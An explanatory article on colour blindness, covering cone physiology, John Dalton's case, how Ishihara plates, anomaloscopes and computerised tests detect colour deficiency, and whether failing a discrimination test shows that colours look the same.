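# Can colour-blind people be shown to lack colour experience? What discrimination tests establish and where they stop

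## What is colour blindness, and what might a colour-blind person lack?

Colour blindness is difficulty telling apart colours that most people distinguish easily. It is usually inherited and usually affects reds and greens. The review *Worldwide prevalence of red-green color deficiency* (2012) reports that the red-green forms affect about 8% of men and 0.4% of women of European descent, and between 4% and 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men. Optometrists detect the condition by testing discrimination, the ability to tell two stimuli apart reliably, as shown by a person's behaviour. The best-known tests are the Ishihara plates, many of which show a number in coloured dots that most people can read and colour-blind people cannot.

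A person who fails such a test cannot do something that others can. Vision scientists and philosophers disagree about what else follows, especially about the person's colour experience, meaning what it is like for them to see a colour, as distinct from what they can tell apart or name. The usual textbook answer is that people with the more common severe forms of colour blindness see only yellows, blues and greys. The philosophers Byrne and Hilbert (2010) call this answer the orthodoxy in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, but they also quote a standard 1979 textbook in which the vision scientist Robert Boynton doubted that anyone could ever fully settle the question.

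### How the eye gets colour from light

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has two kinds of receptor. Rods work in dim light, while cones provide daylight and colour vision. Most people have three types of cone, each with its own photopigment, a molecule that absorbs light. The types are named for the part of the spectrum to which they respond best: short-wavelength (S), middle-wavelength (M) and long-wavelength (L). Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, give the peaks as roughly 430, 530 and 560 nanometres. The visible spectrum runs from about 400 nanometres (violet) to 700 (red). The popular names "blue", "green" and "red" cones are a little misleading, because light at the L cone's peak looks yellowish green and each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths that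 overlaps with the ranges of the others.

A single cone cannot signal wavelength. Its output depends on how many photons it absorbs, and each absorbed photon has the same effect whatever its wavelength. Suppose, in invented round numbers, that an M cone absorbs 10 of every 100 photons at 530 nanometres and 2 of every 100 at 450. Then 100 photons of the first light and 500 of the second both lead to 10 absorptions, so the cone responds identically to a dim green light and a strong blue one. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. It follows, as *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* puts it, that every single photoreceptor is itself colour-blind.

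Colour information comes from comparing cones. Suppose an L cone beside the M cone absorbs 8 photons in 100 at 530 nanometres and 1 in 100 at 450. Of the two lights that the M cone could not tell apart, the green now produces 8 absorptions in the L cone and the blue produces 5. The ratio of M to L absorptions is therefore 10 to 8 for the green light and 10 to 5 for the blue. Making either light brighter raises both cones' responses but doesn't change their ratio, so the ratio provides information about wavelength that neither cone provides alone.

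Even with three cone types, the eye loses a great deal of information about light. A light can contain any mixture of wavelengths, but the cones reduce it to three numbers. Many physically different lights therefore produce the same three numbers, and an observer cannot tell them apart because no later stage of vision can recover the difference. Such lights are called metamers. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* gives the example of a pure light at 580 nanometres, which looks yellow, and a suitably balanced mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres, which looks exactly the same. Colour television depends on metamers, using three kinds of phosphor to match nearly every light in a scene. Two fabrics that match in the shop may also clash at home, because a change of lighting can break a match between surfaces that reflect light differently.

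Metamers matter to the argument about colour blindness because they show that everybody fails some colour discriminations. A person with normal colour vision, called a trichromat, has three working cone types and needs a mixture of three lights to match any given light. Somebody with fewer cone types has all the same metamers and many more, including pairs of lights that look red and green to a trichromat.

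Nerve cells behind the cones compare the cones' outputs. According to the opponent-process theory, which the German physiologist Ewald Hering proposed in the nineteenth century as a rival to the three-receptor account, they do this in three channels: red-green, yellow-blue and light-dark. In the simplified modern version that Byrne and Hilbert set out, the red-green channel computes L − M, where the letters stand for the outputs of the cones. Positive values signal red, negative values signal green, and zero signals neither. The yellow-blue channel computes (L + M) − S, with positive values for yellow and negative values for blue, and the light-dark channel computes L + M. Real visual systems are more complicated. Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity in perception*, describe retinal cells that do compare L with M, and S with the other two, but they add that the cortex transforms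 these signals several times, so the output of a retinal channel does not directly give the hue a person sees.

### The kinds of colour blindness

People with only two working cone types are called dichromats, and they need to mix only two lights to match any other. A protanope lacks the L pigment and a deuteranope lacks the M pigment. Both confuse reds with greens because they can't compare L and M signals. Together they make up about 2% of men. A third kind of dichromat, the tritanope, lacks the S pigment and has trouble distinguishing colours along the blue-yellow dimension. Fewer than one person in 10,000 is a tritanope, and the condition is equally common in men and women.

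The red-green forms of colour blindness are more common in men because the genes for the L and M pigments are on the X chromosome. These genes lie next to each other, and during human evolution they have often undergone deletions, duplications and exchanges of material. *Color vision diversity and significance in primates* explains that the eye uses only the first two genes in the row. A man is a dichromat if he has only one such gene, or if the first two are the same. A woman has a second X chromosome, which is likely to carry a normal set. The gene for the S pigment is on chromosome 7, and both men and women have two copies of that chromosome.

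Exchanges between the neighbouring genes can also produce a hybrid gene, which codes for a pigment with shifted sensitivity. The result is an anomalous trichromat, who still has three cone types, but two of them have unusually similar sensitivities. In deuteranomaly, the most common form, the normal M pigment is missing and the person has two slightly different L pigments; in protanomaly there are two M pigments and no L. The two cone types respond almost alike, so small differences in redness or greenness are hard to detect, though how similar the responses are varies a great deal from person to person. Bosten (2019), in *The known unknowns of anomalous trichromacy*, calls anomalous trichromacy the most common minority type of colour vision and warns that the label covers wide differences in both genes and perception.

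Congenital achromatopsia, total colour blindness from birth, is another matter. According to the review *Molecular Mechanisms Governing Sight Loss in Inherited Cone Disorders*, achromatopsia affects about one European in 30,000, and in most cases the cones are there in the retina but do not respond to light. The commonest cause is a fault in one of two genes that together build a channel in the cone's membrane, without which the cone cannot turn light into an electrical signal. That leaves the rods to do all the work of seeing. These people find daylight painfully bright, their eyes make involuntary movements, and many cannot make out at six metres what a normal eye makes out at sixty. (Brain damage can also abolish colour vision in somebody whose cones work perfectly well, a condition called cerebral achromatopsia.)

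The name "colour blindness" fits only a tiny minority of the people it is applied to, since most of them see colours. The retired physician James Franklin, in *John Dalton’s eyes*, credits the term to the Scottish physicist David Brewster and notes that doctors now prefer "defective color vision" because the older phrase implies a total loss. A protanope or deuteranope easily tells a lemon from a cornflower, and the main dispute about them is over which hues they see. Many colour-blind people do not know their sight is unusual. Almustanyir (2025), in *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency*, reports that people often find out only in adolescence or adulthood.

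### John Dalton's geranium

John Dalton (1766–1844), the English chemist who later brought atomic theory into chemistry, found out late that he was colour-blind. He had studied the theory of light and colours as a young man without realising that his own vision was unusual. He agreed with other people about what was white, yellow or green, but blue, purple, pink and crimson all looked to him like kinds of blue, and he blamed this on confusion in the colour names. When he sincerely asked whether a flower was blue or pink, people thought he was joking.

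In the autumn of 1792, John Dalton looked at a pink geranium by candlelight. By day the flower had appeared to him "almost an exact sky-blue", but by candlelight it had no blue in it and was what he called red, a colour in striking contrast to blue. His brother saw the change too, but his friends did not. The flower probably changed colour for the brothers because candlelight contains far less short-wavelength light than daylight. A pink petal reflects light from both ends of the spectrum. If an eye has only two cone signals to compare, removing most of the short-wavelength light can shift the petal's colour from one side of neutral to the other.

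Dalton then tested himself with a prism and found "only two or at most three distinctions" in the sun's spectrum, where others counted six colours. In 1794 he described this to the Literary and Philosophical Society of Manchester, in the first systematic study of the condition. He supposed that the fluid inside his eyes was tinted blue and filtered out red light, and he left instructions for a doctor to check after his death. Joseph Ransome did so on 28 July 1844, the day after Dalton died. The fluid from one eye was perfectly clear. Ransome cut away the back of the other eye, looked through it at scarlet and green objects, and saw no distortion of their colours.

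Dalton's dried eyes survived in Manchester, and in 1995 a team that included the geneticist David Hunt and the psychologist John Mollon took a few slivers of tissue from them, each about a millimetre long. As Hunt described the work to the news service BioWorld, the team used short pieces of DNA designed to bind to either the L or the M pigment gene and copy it. They found the L gene but not the M gene, which made Dalton a deuteranope. Commentators had agreed from Dalton's own descriptions that he lacked the L pigment, and Thomas Young, who first proposed the three-receptor theory, had suggested the same in Dalton's lifetime. Hunt and Mollon concluded that one should be very cautious in interpreting what colour-blind people say about their own condition.

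Dalton's DNA shows which pigment he almost certainly lacked, and from that we can work out which lights he must have confused. The DNA doesn't directly show how the geranium looked to him. He called it sky-blue, but he had learned that word from people with three cone types, who used it for the sky and would never have used it for this flower.

### Four meanings of "lacks colour experience"

Dalton also wrote that the face of a laurel leaf was a good match to a stick of red sealing wax. The Science and Industry Museum in Manchester, which has a piece of wax thought to be his, has photographed the two together through a filter to suggest what he saw. Someone who concludes from the match that Dalton lacked colour experience might have any of these claims in mind:

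1. Dalton could not tell the leaf and the wax apart by their colour.
2. The leaf and the wax looked the same colour to him.
3. He never experienced red or green.
4. He had no colour experience at all.

Whether he could tell the samples apart is a question about performance, which an experimenter can test by presenting them repeatedly, removing give-away differences in brightness and texture, and counting the right answers. A score no better than guessing shows that he could not, but only for those samples under those conditions. Isherwood and colleagues note, for instance, that dichromats can behave like trichromats when the coloured area is large, because rods and the uneven make-up of the retina supply extra information.

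Whether the samples looked the same is a question about experience. Byrne and Hilbert illustrate the relevant sense of "looks" with a bright blue car in a garage with orange lighting. Somebody who parks there every day knows at a glance that the car is blue and may say that it looks blue, but in the relevant sense it looks bluish black. Looking the same in this sense usually goes with being impossible to tell apart, but in principle one can occur without the other. *The legacy of Perley G. Nutting Jr*, a review of research on colour discrimination, points out that a sensation of difference is logically distinct from a difference of sensations. Some discriminations may depend on mechanisms that detect the edge between two patches, and a person could notice such an edge without being able to say how the patches differ in colour. Inferring sameness of appearance from a test score requires a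 further assumption about how the workings of the visual system relate to what a person sees.

The claim that Dalton never experienced red or green covers every object he ever looked at, in every light, not just the leaf and the wax. Even if those two looked exactly alike to him, both might have looked red, green, yellowish grey, or some hue that no trichromat has ever seen. The matching data fit all of these possibilities equally well. Byrne and Hilbert make the general point that discrimination data are compatible with a green light of 510 nanometres looking to a dichromat just as an orange light of 620 nanometres looks to everyone else. Passing a discrimination test would not settle the question either. In *What do the colour-blind see?*, the philosopher Justin Broackes (2009) insists that telling red from green is different from having sensations of red and green, since a dichromat might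 sort the samples by some cue such as lightness. Dalton did describe some things as red and others as green, but scholars still disagree about how literally to take him. Evidence on the claim has to come from other sources, such as how dichromats name colours and judge their likeness, or reports from the rare people who have one colour-blind eye and can compare it with the other.

It is hardly credible that Dalton had no colour experience at all, since he saw a flower change from blue to its striking opposite by candlelight. The claim is worth taking seriously only for people with achromatopsia, and even for them a failed test is not enough to establish it. A person to whom everything looked the same shade of blue, varying only in lightness, would fail every test of colour discrimination as completely as someone who saw only greys. Having never seen any other hue, that person might have no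 reason to mention the blue.

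## How do Ishihara plates and colour-matching tests detect colour blindness?

John Dalton noticed by chance that a laurel leaf matched his sealing wax in colour, at least to him. Designers of colour-vision tests have to produce such matches deliberately, so they need to know which colours a protanope or a deuteranope will confuse.

### Confusion lines

Vision scientists plot lights on a chromaticity diagram, a flat map that leaves out brightness. Any mixture of two lights falls on the straight line between them. Byrne and Hilbert use this property to work out which colours a protanope, who has no L cones, will confuse. Light at 700 nanometres, the deep red end of the spectrum, stimulates the L cones and has almost no effect on the M and S cones. If an experimenter adds this red to a green light of 520 nanometres, a trichromat sees the green turn yellowish and, with enough red, orange. A protanope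 detects no difference, because the M and S cones respond just as they did before. The line from 520 to 700 on the diagram is therefore a confusion line, which joins colours that a given kind of dichromat cannot tell apart when brightness is equal.

Other spectral colours give other confusion lines, and for a protanope they all meet at the 700-nanometre point. Lights on different lines produce different ratios of M to S response, so a protanope can tell them apart. One line passes through white and reaches the edge of the diagram at about 495 nanometres, a blue-green. A protanope therefore cannot distinguish this blue-green from white, though no trichromat would confuse the two. A tritanope's lines meet near 400 nanometres, at the violet end. A deuteranope's lines meet at a point outside the range of real lights, because no real light stimulates the M cones alone.

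In *Deficiencies and Evolution of Color Vision*, Zhu (2024) draws the same lines in a space whose three axes are the L, M and S responses. A protanope's confusion lines run parallel to the L axis in this space, because moving along one changes only the L response, which protanopes lack. Projecting the space onto a flat diagram makes the parallel lines converge, like railway tracks in a photograph.

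### How a plate removes the other clues

The plates that the Japanese ophthalmologist Shinobu Ishihara first published in 1917 consist of separate dots that vary at random in size and lightness. If a plate showed a solid figure on a plain ground, a colour-blind person could find the figure by its edge or by a slight difference in lightness, even if the two colours lay on the same confusion line. In Ishihara's plates every dot has its own edge, so edges don't outline the figure.

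An example with invented numbers shows why lightness doesn't help either. Suppose each dot in the figure produces responses of 60 in the L cones, 40 in the M cones and 10 in the S cones, while each dot in the ground produces 50, 40 and 10. A protanope has only the M and S responses, and their ratio is 4 for every dot on the page. A trichromat gets an L:M ratio of 1.5 from the figure and 1.25 from the ground, and so can see the figure as redder. So far, however, the figure dots also produce more response in total, and somebody with L cones might pick them out as slightly brighter. Printing some dots darker and others lighter prevents this, because it multiplies all three responses by the same factor:

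| Dot | L | M | S | M:S | L:M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 60 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ground | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Figure, darkened (× 0.8) | 48 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ground, lightened (× 1.2) | 60 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 1.25 |

The darkened figure dot produces less response than the lightened ground dot in every type of cone. When hundreds of dots are scaled at random, viewers can't use brightness to tell which ones belong together. The scaling doesn't change the ratios between cone responses, so the trichromat can still read the number and the protanope still gets a ratio of 4 from every dot.

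These dots would not detect a deuteranope, who has L and S cones and would get an L:S ratio of 6 from the figure and 5 from the ground. Ishihara's screening plates detect both kinds of dichromat partly because of the colours he chose. Protanopes and deuteranopes make very similar confusions among reds, yellows and yellow-greens (Dain, 2002). The plates also contain random variation along the yellow-blue dimension (Barbur and Rodriguez-Carmona, 2017, *Colour vision requirements in visually demanding occupations*). If the S response in the example varied between 8 and 12, the deuteranope's L:S ratio would range from 5 to 7.5 in the figure and from about 4.2 to 6.3 in the ground, so many dots could belong to either. A trichromat could still separate figure from ground by the L:M ratio, which does not involve the S cones.

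### The kinds of plate

The full edition has 38 plates. The first 25 show numbers, and the rest show winding paths that people who cannot read numbers can trace with a finger. Plate 1 shows a 12 that colour-blind people can also read, which lets the examiner check that the person understands the task. *Assessing the Severity of Color Vision Loss with Implications for Aviation* (Rodriguez-Carmona, O'Neill-Biba and Barbur, 2012) sorts the other number plates into four designs.

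On the transformation plates (2 to 9), trichromats read one number and colour-blind people typically read another, such as 3 instead of 8 or 21 instead of 74. The dots that close the left side of the 8 differ from the background only in the red-green direction, so a colour-blind reader cannot pick them out. The dots that form the 3 also differ in the yellow-blue direction, so they remain visible. According to the design magazine Eye (2005), Ishihara paired numerals whose shapes overlap, such as 8 and 3 or 6 and 5, and the rounded ends of his italic figures helped them blend into the dots. A confident answer of "3" is better evidence of colour blindness than no answer, because inattention or poor eyesight would rarely lead someone to the predicted number.

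The vanishing plates (10 to 17) work like the invented example above. Trichromats read a number and colour-blind people usually see none.

The hidden-digit plates (18 to 21) work the other way round, and colour-blind people can often read a number that trichromats miss. Suppose every dot produces an M response of 40, the S response is 12 for figure dots and 8 for ground dots, and the L response is randomly 50 or 60 in both. A protanope's M:S ratio is then 3.3 for figure dots and 5 for ground dots, which marks out the digit. A trichromat's eye gets the same ratios, but it also gets a conspicuous patchwork of redder and greener dots that is unrelated to the digit and camouflages it. A trichromat who misses the number has not lost any ability to discriminate, and could presumably tell a figure dot from a ground dot if the two were side by side.

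The effect is real but unreliable. *A proposed correction in the weighted method to score the Ishihara test* (Miquilini, Ratis and colleagues, 2019) reports that at most 23% of the colour-blind participants gave the normal answer, "no number", on any hidden-digit plate. Yet a third of the participants with normal colour vision got plate 20 wrong by reporting a number. Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Almost all their normal trichromats saw no number on these plates, but so did more than 60% of the deutans (deuteranopes and deuteranomalous people) on plates 18 and 21. The difference is probably due to whom they tested. Miquilini and colleagues counted people as colour-blind only if they made at least eight errors, while Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues included many people with mild deficiencies, who see enough of the red-green patchwork for it to hide the digit.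 Many scoring rules leave out the hidden-digit plates.

The classification plates (22 to 25), which each show two digits, separate deutans from protans (protanopes and protanomalous people). According to Dain, these plates test blues and purples, where the two groups' confusions differ most. On plate 22, which shows 26, a protanope typically reads only the 6 and a deuteranope only the 2. Barbur and Rodriguez-Carmona found that these plates are often inconclusive. Under the strictest scoring, the plates correctly classified 60% of deutans and 38% of protans, and left most of the others undecided.

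### Matching a yellow light

An anomaloscope gives better evidence about which cone pigment a person lacks. The person looks through an eyepiece at two fields, one lit by pure yellow light and the other by a mixture of red and green. *Variability of Rayleigh and Moreland test results using anomaloscope in young adults* describes an instrument that uses wavelengths of 589 nanometres for the yellow, 666 for the red and 549 for the green. One control changes the proportion of red to green, and another the brightness of the yellow. The S cones hardly respond to any of these lights, so whether the two fields match depends on the L and M cones alone.

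Suppose, again in invented numbers, that pure red produces an L response of 20 and an M response of 5, pure green produces 20 and 25, and the yellow produces 20 and 15. An equal mixture of red and green also produces 20 and 15, so it matches the yellow, and a trichromat will reject any mixture much redder or greener. A deuteranope has only the L response, which is 20 for the yellow and every mixture, and so will accept any mixture from pure red to pure green. A protanope has only the M response, which is 5 for pure red and 15 for the yellow, but dimming the yellow to a third of its brightness makes them equal. Protanopes can match every other mixture by adjusting the yellow's brightness in the same way, and an examiner can recognise them by how far they dim it to match the red.

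Most anomalous trichromats accept only some of the mixtures, and these differ from the normal match. Protanomalous people need more red in the mixture and deuteranomalous people need more green. The position of a person's matches is a good guide to their cone pigments but a poorer guide to how well they discriminate colours. Barbur and Rodriguez-Carmona report that some anomalous trichromats notice small changes in the mixture as well as anyone, and that a few people make a normal match even though their red-green discrimination is slightly weak.

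Researchers use the anomaloscope as a standard for checking other tests, but it is expensive and slow. The German physiologist Willibald Nagel introduced his version in 1907, and it went out of production more than thirty years ago. *Comparison of Heidelberg Multi-Color Anomaloskop with NEITZ anomaloscope OT-II* reports that few ophthalmologists are familiar with the instruments that replaced it.

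### Arranging caps and measuring thresholds

In the arrangement tests that the American psychologist Dean Farnsworth devised, a person orders coloured caps so that each sits beside the caps most like it. The caps are similar in lightness, so hue is the main guide. The Farnsworth-Munsell 100-Hue test has 85 caps, despite its name, and a higher error score means worse discrimination. *Keeping an eye on Parkinson's disease*, a review of vision in that illness, notes that the test is highly accurate and popular in research. The shorter D-15 test has 15 movable caps from around the whole circle of hues. A trichromat's order follows the circle, while a dichromat's tends to jump across it. For example, a dichromat may put a blue-green cap next to a purple one because the two lie near the same confusion line. The examiner draws the person's order on a diagram of the circle, and the direction of the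 jumps indicates the missing cone type. The person doesn't have to name any of the colours.

Computerised tests measure a threshold, the smallest colour difference a person can detect. In the Cambridge Colour Test, the person sees a field of discs of varying brightness, some of which differ in colour from the rest and form a ring with a gap. The person says which way the gap faces. *Screen Time at 6 Years Old and Visual Function in Early Adolescence* describes an adapted version in which each correct answer brings the ring's colour closer to the background's, along a protan, deutan or tritan confusion line. A dichromat needs a much larger difference along one of these lines than along the others.

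The Colour Assessment and Diagnosis (CAD) test shows a coloured square moving diagonally across a flickering grey pattern. The flicker masks any difference in brightness between the square and its surroundings. The person presses one of four buttons to show which way the square moved, and the computer finds their threshold in each of 16 colour directions in about 12 minutes. One CAD unit is the average threshold of 330 young trichromats, so someone with a red-green threshold of 5 units needs five times the average colour signal. According to Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues, at one red-green unit the responses to the square and its background differ by only about 0.4% in the L cones and 0.75% in the M cones. At one blue-yellow unit, the S-cone responses differ by about 8%.

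### How often the plates are right

A screening test's sensitivity is the proportion of colour-blind people who fail it, and its specificity is the proportion of people with normal colour vision who pass. For the Ishihara test, both depend heavily on how many errors the examiner allows. Evans, Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter evaluation of the Colour Vision Screener test*, compiled results from earlier studies, the largest of which compared the plates with an anomaloscope and the CAD test in 1,827 people. The last column assumes that 8% of men are colour-blind.

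| Errors allowed | Plates scored | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance that a man who fails is colour-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–25 | 99% | 81% | 31% |
| 0 | 1–15 | 99% | 89% | 44% |
| 2 | 1–17 | 97% | 99% | 88% |
| 4 | 1–21 | 96% | 99% | 94% |

The last column can be worked out for a group of 1,000 men, 80 of whom are colour-blind. If the examiner allows no errors on plates 1 to 25, then 79 of the colour-blind men fail, along with 175 (19%) of the other 920. Only 79 of the 254 men who fail, or 31%, are colour-blind. If the examiner allows two errors on plates 1 to 17, about 78 colour-blind men fail along with 9 or 10 of the others, so nearly 90% of those who fail are colour-blind.

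The same calculation gives a very different result for women. Of every 1,000 women, only about 4 are colour-blind. Nearly all of them would fail under the two-error rule, but so would about 10 women with normal colour vision. A woman who fails is therefore more likely than not to have normal colour vision, and needs a second test before anyone tells her she is colour-blind.

Many of the false alarms have little to do with colour. Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues gave the first 25 plates to 236 trichromats, and 45 made at least one mistake. The most common mistake was reading the 97 on plate 12 as 87, which 24 people did. A colour-blind person usually sees no number there, so an examiner who writes down the answers, rather than just counting errors, can often recognise such a misreading.

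The sensitivity figures also have a weakness. About four-fifths of the 1,827 people were colour-blind, far more than in the general population, and people who come to a testing centre may not be typical of everyone with the condition. Evans and colleagues cite a study of 193 young Norwegian men in which gene testing identified a red-green deficiency in 10.4% and the Ishihara plates in only 5.2%. Those percentages represent about 20 men and 10 men, too few to show that the plates generally miss half of all cases, and much larger surveys using the plates have found the expected 8%. The Norwegian study does suggest that some men with unusual pigment genes can read the plates well enough to pass.

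The number of errors also doesn't measure how severe somebody's colour blindness is. Among colour-blind people who made more than 15 errors, Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues found red-green thresholds from 3 to 24 CAD units. Some plates are much harder than others, with 92% of deutans getting plate 12 wrong but only 29% getting plate 21 wrong.

Newer computerised tests avoid much of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The Colour Vision Screener, a shorter test related to the CAD test, takes two or three minutes and shows colours at the limit of what a normal trichromat of the person's age can detect. Evans and colleagues tried it on 430 people at nine centres. All 250 colour-blind participants failed, and only one of the 180 normal trichromats failed the red-green part. That 22-year-old's CAD threshold was 1.77, just inside the normal limit of 1.79 for that age. Almustanyir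 (2025), in *Evaluation of the performance of the Waggoner computerised colour vision test*, used dotted plates on an iPad to test 52 people with normal colour vision and 135 with red-green deficiencies. Sensitivity was 97.7% and specificity 98%, and the three colour-blind people who passed the first session were all deuteranomalous.

### How a test can give the wrong result

Examiners should use printed plates in daylight or under a lamp that closely imitates it. The inks lie along a confusion line in daylight, but other lighting can shift them off it, and a protanope might then read a number that should be invisible to them. Plates also fade and collect fingerprints. Miquilini and colleagues list differences in printing between copies, yellowing of the eye's lens with age and poor eyesight as other possible causes of error.

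Screens vary in how they display colours, though they don't fade in the same way. Evans and colleagues point out that nobody can know which colour an uncalibrated screen is showing. They obtained their results on calibrated displays, so the figures may not apply to the free version of the Colour Vision Screener that people run on their own computers, and are even less likely to apply to a picture of an Ishihara plate on a website.

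Some people pass by memorising the plates. Aspiring pilots have a strong motive to do so, and even when the plates are shuffled, a colour-blind applicant can learn to recognise one from the pattern of light and dark dots at a particular spot. European aviation rules require shuffling and strict scoring. Chorley writes in *A Modified Protocol for Color Vision Screening Using Ishihara* that the strict scoring has reportedly raised the false-alarm rate to about 50%. When Chorley rotated the plates and gave a second attempt to people who had made one or two errors, the rate fell to 5.9%. In January 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped accepting the printed cards for new applicants. The replacements are computerised tests that present their images in random order, according to *New rules for color vision testing* from AOPA, the American pilots' association.

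People with colour-deficient vision can pass some occupational tests without cheating. The FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* accepts a red-green CAD threshold below 6 units for a deutan and below 12 for a protan, although the upper limit for a young person with normal colour vision is less than 2. These limits reflect a judgement about what pilots need to see.

People can also pretend to be colour-blind. All 742 people whom Rodriguez-Carmona and colleagues tested could read the 12 on plate 1, so somebody who claims to see nothing there either has very poor sight or is not cooperating. Tests with a fixed set of answers are even harder to fake. A person who cannot see the moving square in the CAD test should get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. The chance of guessing wrong 20 times in a row is only 0.3%, so someone who gets 20 in a row wrong has almost certainly seen the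 square and avoided the right button. The Colour Vision Screener includes strongly coloured stimuli that also differ in brightness from the background. If the person identifies fewer than 86% of them, the examiner discards the result.

The Ishihara plates test only red-green discrimination, so they miss other defects of colour vision. The three tritanopes in Barbur and Rodriguez-Carmona's data all passed without error. Tritanopia is very rare, but disease can also damage blue-yellow discrimination. Dain (2004) associates such damage most often with diseases of the retina and of the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind it. Barbur and Rodriguez-Carmona describe a person with diabetes and otherwise normal eyesight who could easily get a perfect score on the Ishihara plates. This person's red-green threshold was 1.71 CAD units, but their yellow-blue threshold was almost four times the average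 for young adults. The Hardy-Rand-Rittler plates and the CAD test cover both red-green and blue-yellow discrimination. *Development and validation of a novel and graded colour saturation threshold test* (Stepnicka, Sarossy and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for disease-related losses that measures how saturated each of eight hues must be for a patient to detect it.

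## If two colours cannot be told apart, do they look the same?

A protanope may look at a pure red light beside a dimmed yellow one in an anomaloscope and accept them as a perfect match. It is natural to conclude that the two lights look the same to him, and that he has therefore never seen red. That reasoning has more steps than it seems to have. Take two lights, A and B, which look red and green to a trichromat, and a person who confuses them:

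1. The person cannot tell A from B.
2. If someone cannot tell A from B, the two lights have the same effect on the part of the brain that the person's experience depends on.
3. If two lights have the same effect on that part of the brain, they look the same.
4. So A and B look the same to this person.
5. If a red light and a green light look the same to someone, that person never experiences red or never experiences green.
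6. So this person lacks a colour experience that trichromats have.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions. The other four are assumptions, and some are much safer than others.

### What a failed test measures

No test can show that somebody's ability to tell two lights apart is exactly zero. Suppose an experimenter shows A or B at random 100 times and the person identifies the light correctly 50 times, which is the average score for guessing. Someone who can identify the light 55% of the time would still score 50 or less in nearly one in five such tests. With 1,000 trials, that person would get half or fewer right in less than one test in a thousand. A long test can therefore make the first premise very probable, but only by showing that any remaining ability is tiny.

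In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley divided experiments into two classes, which helps to show what kind of evidence such a test provides. "Linking Propositions" (1984), by the vision scientist Davida Teller, explains the distinction (reprinted in Noë and Thompson, *Vision and Mind*, 2002). In a Class A experiment, the person judges only whether two stimuli look identical or different. In a Class B experiment, the person can see that the stimuli differ and has to say how they are alike, put them in order, or name their hues. Matching lights in an anomaloscope is a Class A task, while arranging the caps of the D-15 test is a Class B task, because the person orders visibly different caps by similarity.

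Class B results are harder to explain from the workings of the eye. Yellott, Wandell and Cornsweet, in *The beginnings of visual perception*, illustrate the difficulty with brightness. People can judge that the sun is brighter than the sky, although the two differ in colour. Under Abney's law, brightnesses add, so if a red light looks as bright as a green one, and a blue as bright as a yellow, the red and blue together should look as bright as the green and yellow together. The law fails badly when people directly compare steady lights. It does better when they adjust the lights to minimise flicker, and it holds within the limits of measurement when they minimise the visible border between the lights. Yellott and colleagues point out that people making such judgements have to overlook a colour difference they can plainly see, and that nobody knows what determines how well or how willingly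 they do so.

"What colour does this look to you?" is a Class B question. An examiner using an anomaloscope never needs to ask it, which makes the results more secure but limits what they can show.

### Teller's linking propositions

The second and third premises each connect something about the brain with what a person sees or can do. Teller calls such connections linking propositions. Brindley thought only one general linking proposition was secure, namely that if two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, the person's reports of the resulting sensations must also be indistinguishable. In a passage that Yellott and colleagues quote, he called this "very difficult to doubt".

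The third premise is a general principle that Teller calls Identity, which holds that identical states of the nervous system lead to identical sensations. Several brain states can still produce the same experience, but one brain state cannot produce two different experiences. Teller expected most vision scientists to accept this as an axiom, though she noted that the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who believed in a non-physical mind, might not. She also addressed an objection from the physiologist Horace Barlow, that no two responses of the nervous system are ever exactly alike, because even the same light has slightly different effects each time. "Identical" therefore has to mean statistically identical. The responses to A must vary over the same range as the responses to B, and just as often in each direction.

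If identical brain states produce identical sensations, then sensations that differ must come from different brain states. Passing a discrimination test is therefore strong evidence about physiology. Somebody who reliably reads the 74 on an Ishihara plate must have a nervous system that responds differently to the figure and the ground.

The second premise is that if someone cannot tell two lights apart, the lights produce the same state in the brain. Teller calls the corresponding principle Converse Identity: if two sensations are indistinguishable, so are the states of the nervous system. A statement can be true when its converse is false, and Converse Identity is false in its simple form. Two stimuli can affect the receptors differently and become indistinguishable only at a later stage. For example, someone who has just walked into a dark room may fail to see a faint light even though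 their receptors are absorbing its photons.

Teller therefore restated the principle. If a person cannot distinguish two lights, the signals from them must become indistinguishable somewhere at or before the bridge locus, her name for the neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of visual experience. Nobody knows where these neurons are, and some neuroscientists doubt that experience depends on any one place. Still, Teller knew of no case in which careful use of the restated principle had led to a false conclusion. In one striking success, it had led scientists to suspect from the existence of metamers that colour vision depends on only a few kinds of receptor.

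Teller did not think the principle was certain even then, because the bridge locus might have more possible states than there are experiences. That would not weaken the argument about colour blindness, because if A and B produced different brain states but the same experience, they would still look the same. The argument is weakened by the possibility that A and B produce different experiences but the difference is lost before it can affect what the person chooses or says. Her scheme leaves this out, because she treats being unable to tell two stimuli apart as equivalent to having indistinguishable sensations.

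Suppose an experimenter shows someone light A, waits two seconds, shows light B and asks whether the two were the same. The person may have seen two different hues and forgotten the first before answering. Showing the lights side by side would deal with forgetting, but a score at chance cannot show by itself that the lights looked the same, because the person may have experienced a difference that did not affect their answers.

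### Why it matters where the difference disappears

For inherited colour blindness, the argument does not have to rely on the second premise. Suppose light A produces responses of 60 in the L cones, 40 in the M cones and 10 in the S cones, while light B produces 20, 40 and 10. A protanope has no L cones, so both lights produce 40 and 10. Whatever the later stages of the visual system compute from those two numbers, the result must be the same for both lights.

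Later stages can add memories, expectations and random variation, which might make a light look slightly different from one minute to the next. But they cannot make A look systematically different from B, because the cones pass on no information about which light is present. Together with the third premise, this implies that the two lights look the same.

The test can still check whether the cones are the only source of information. If the protanope scores well above chance, they must be using something else to tell the lights apart, such as signals from the rods or a slight difference in brightness. If the score stays at chance, the behavioural and physiological evidence support each other. Yellott and colleagues count colour matching among the few visual phenomena that science can explain completely, because researchers know that the information is lost in the cones.

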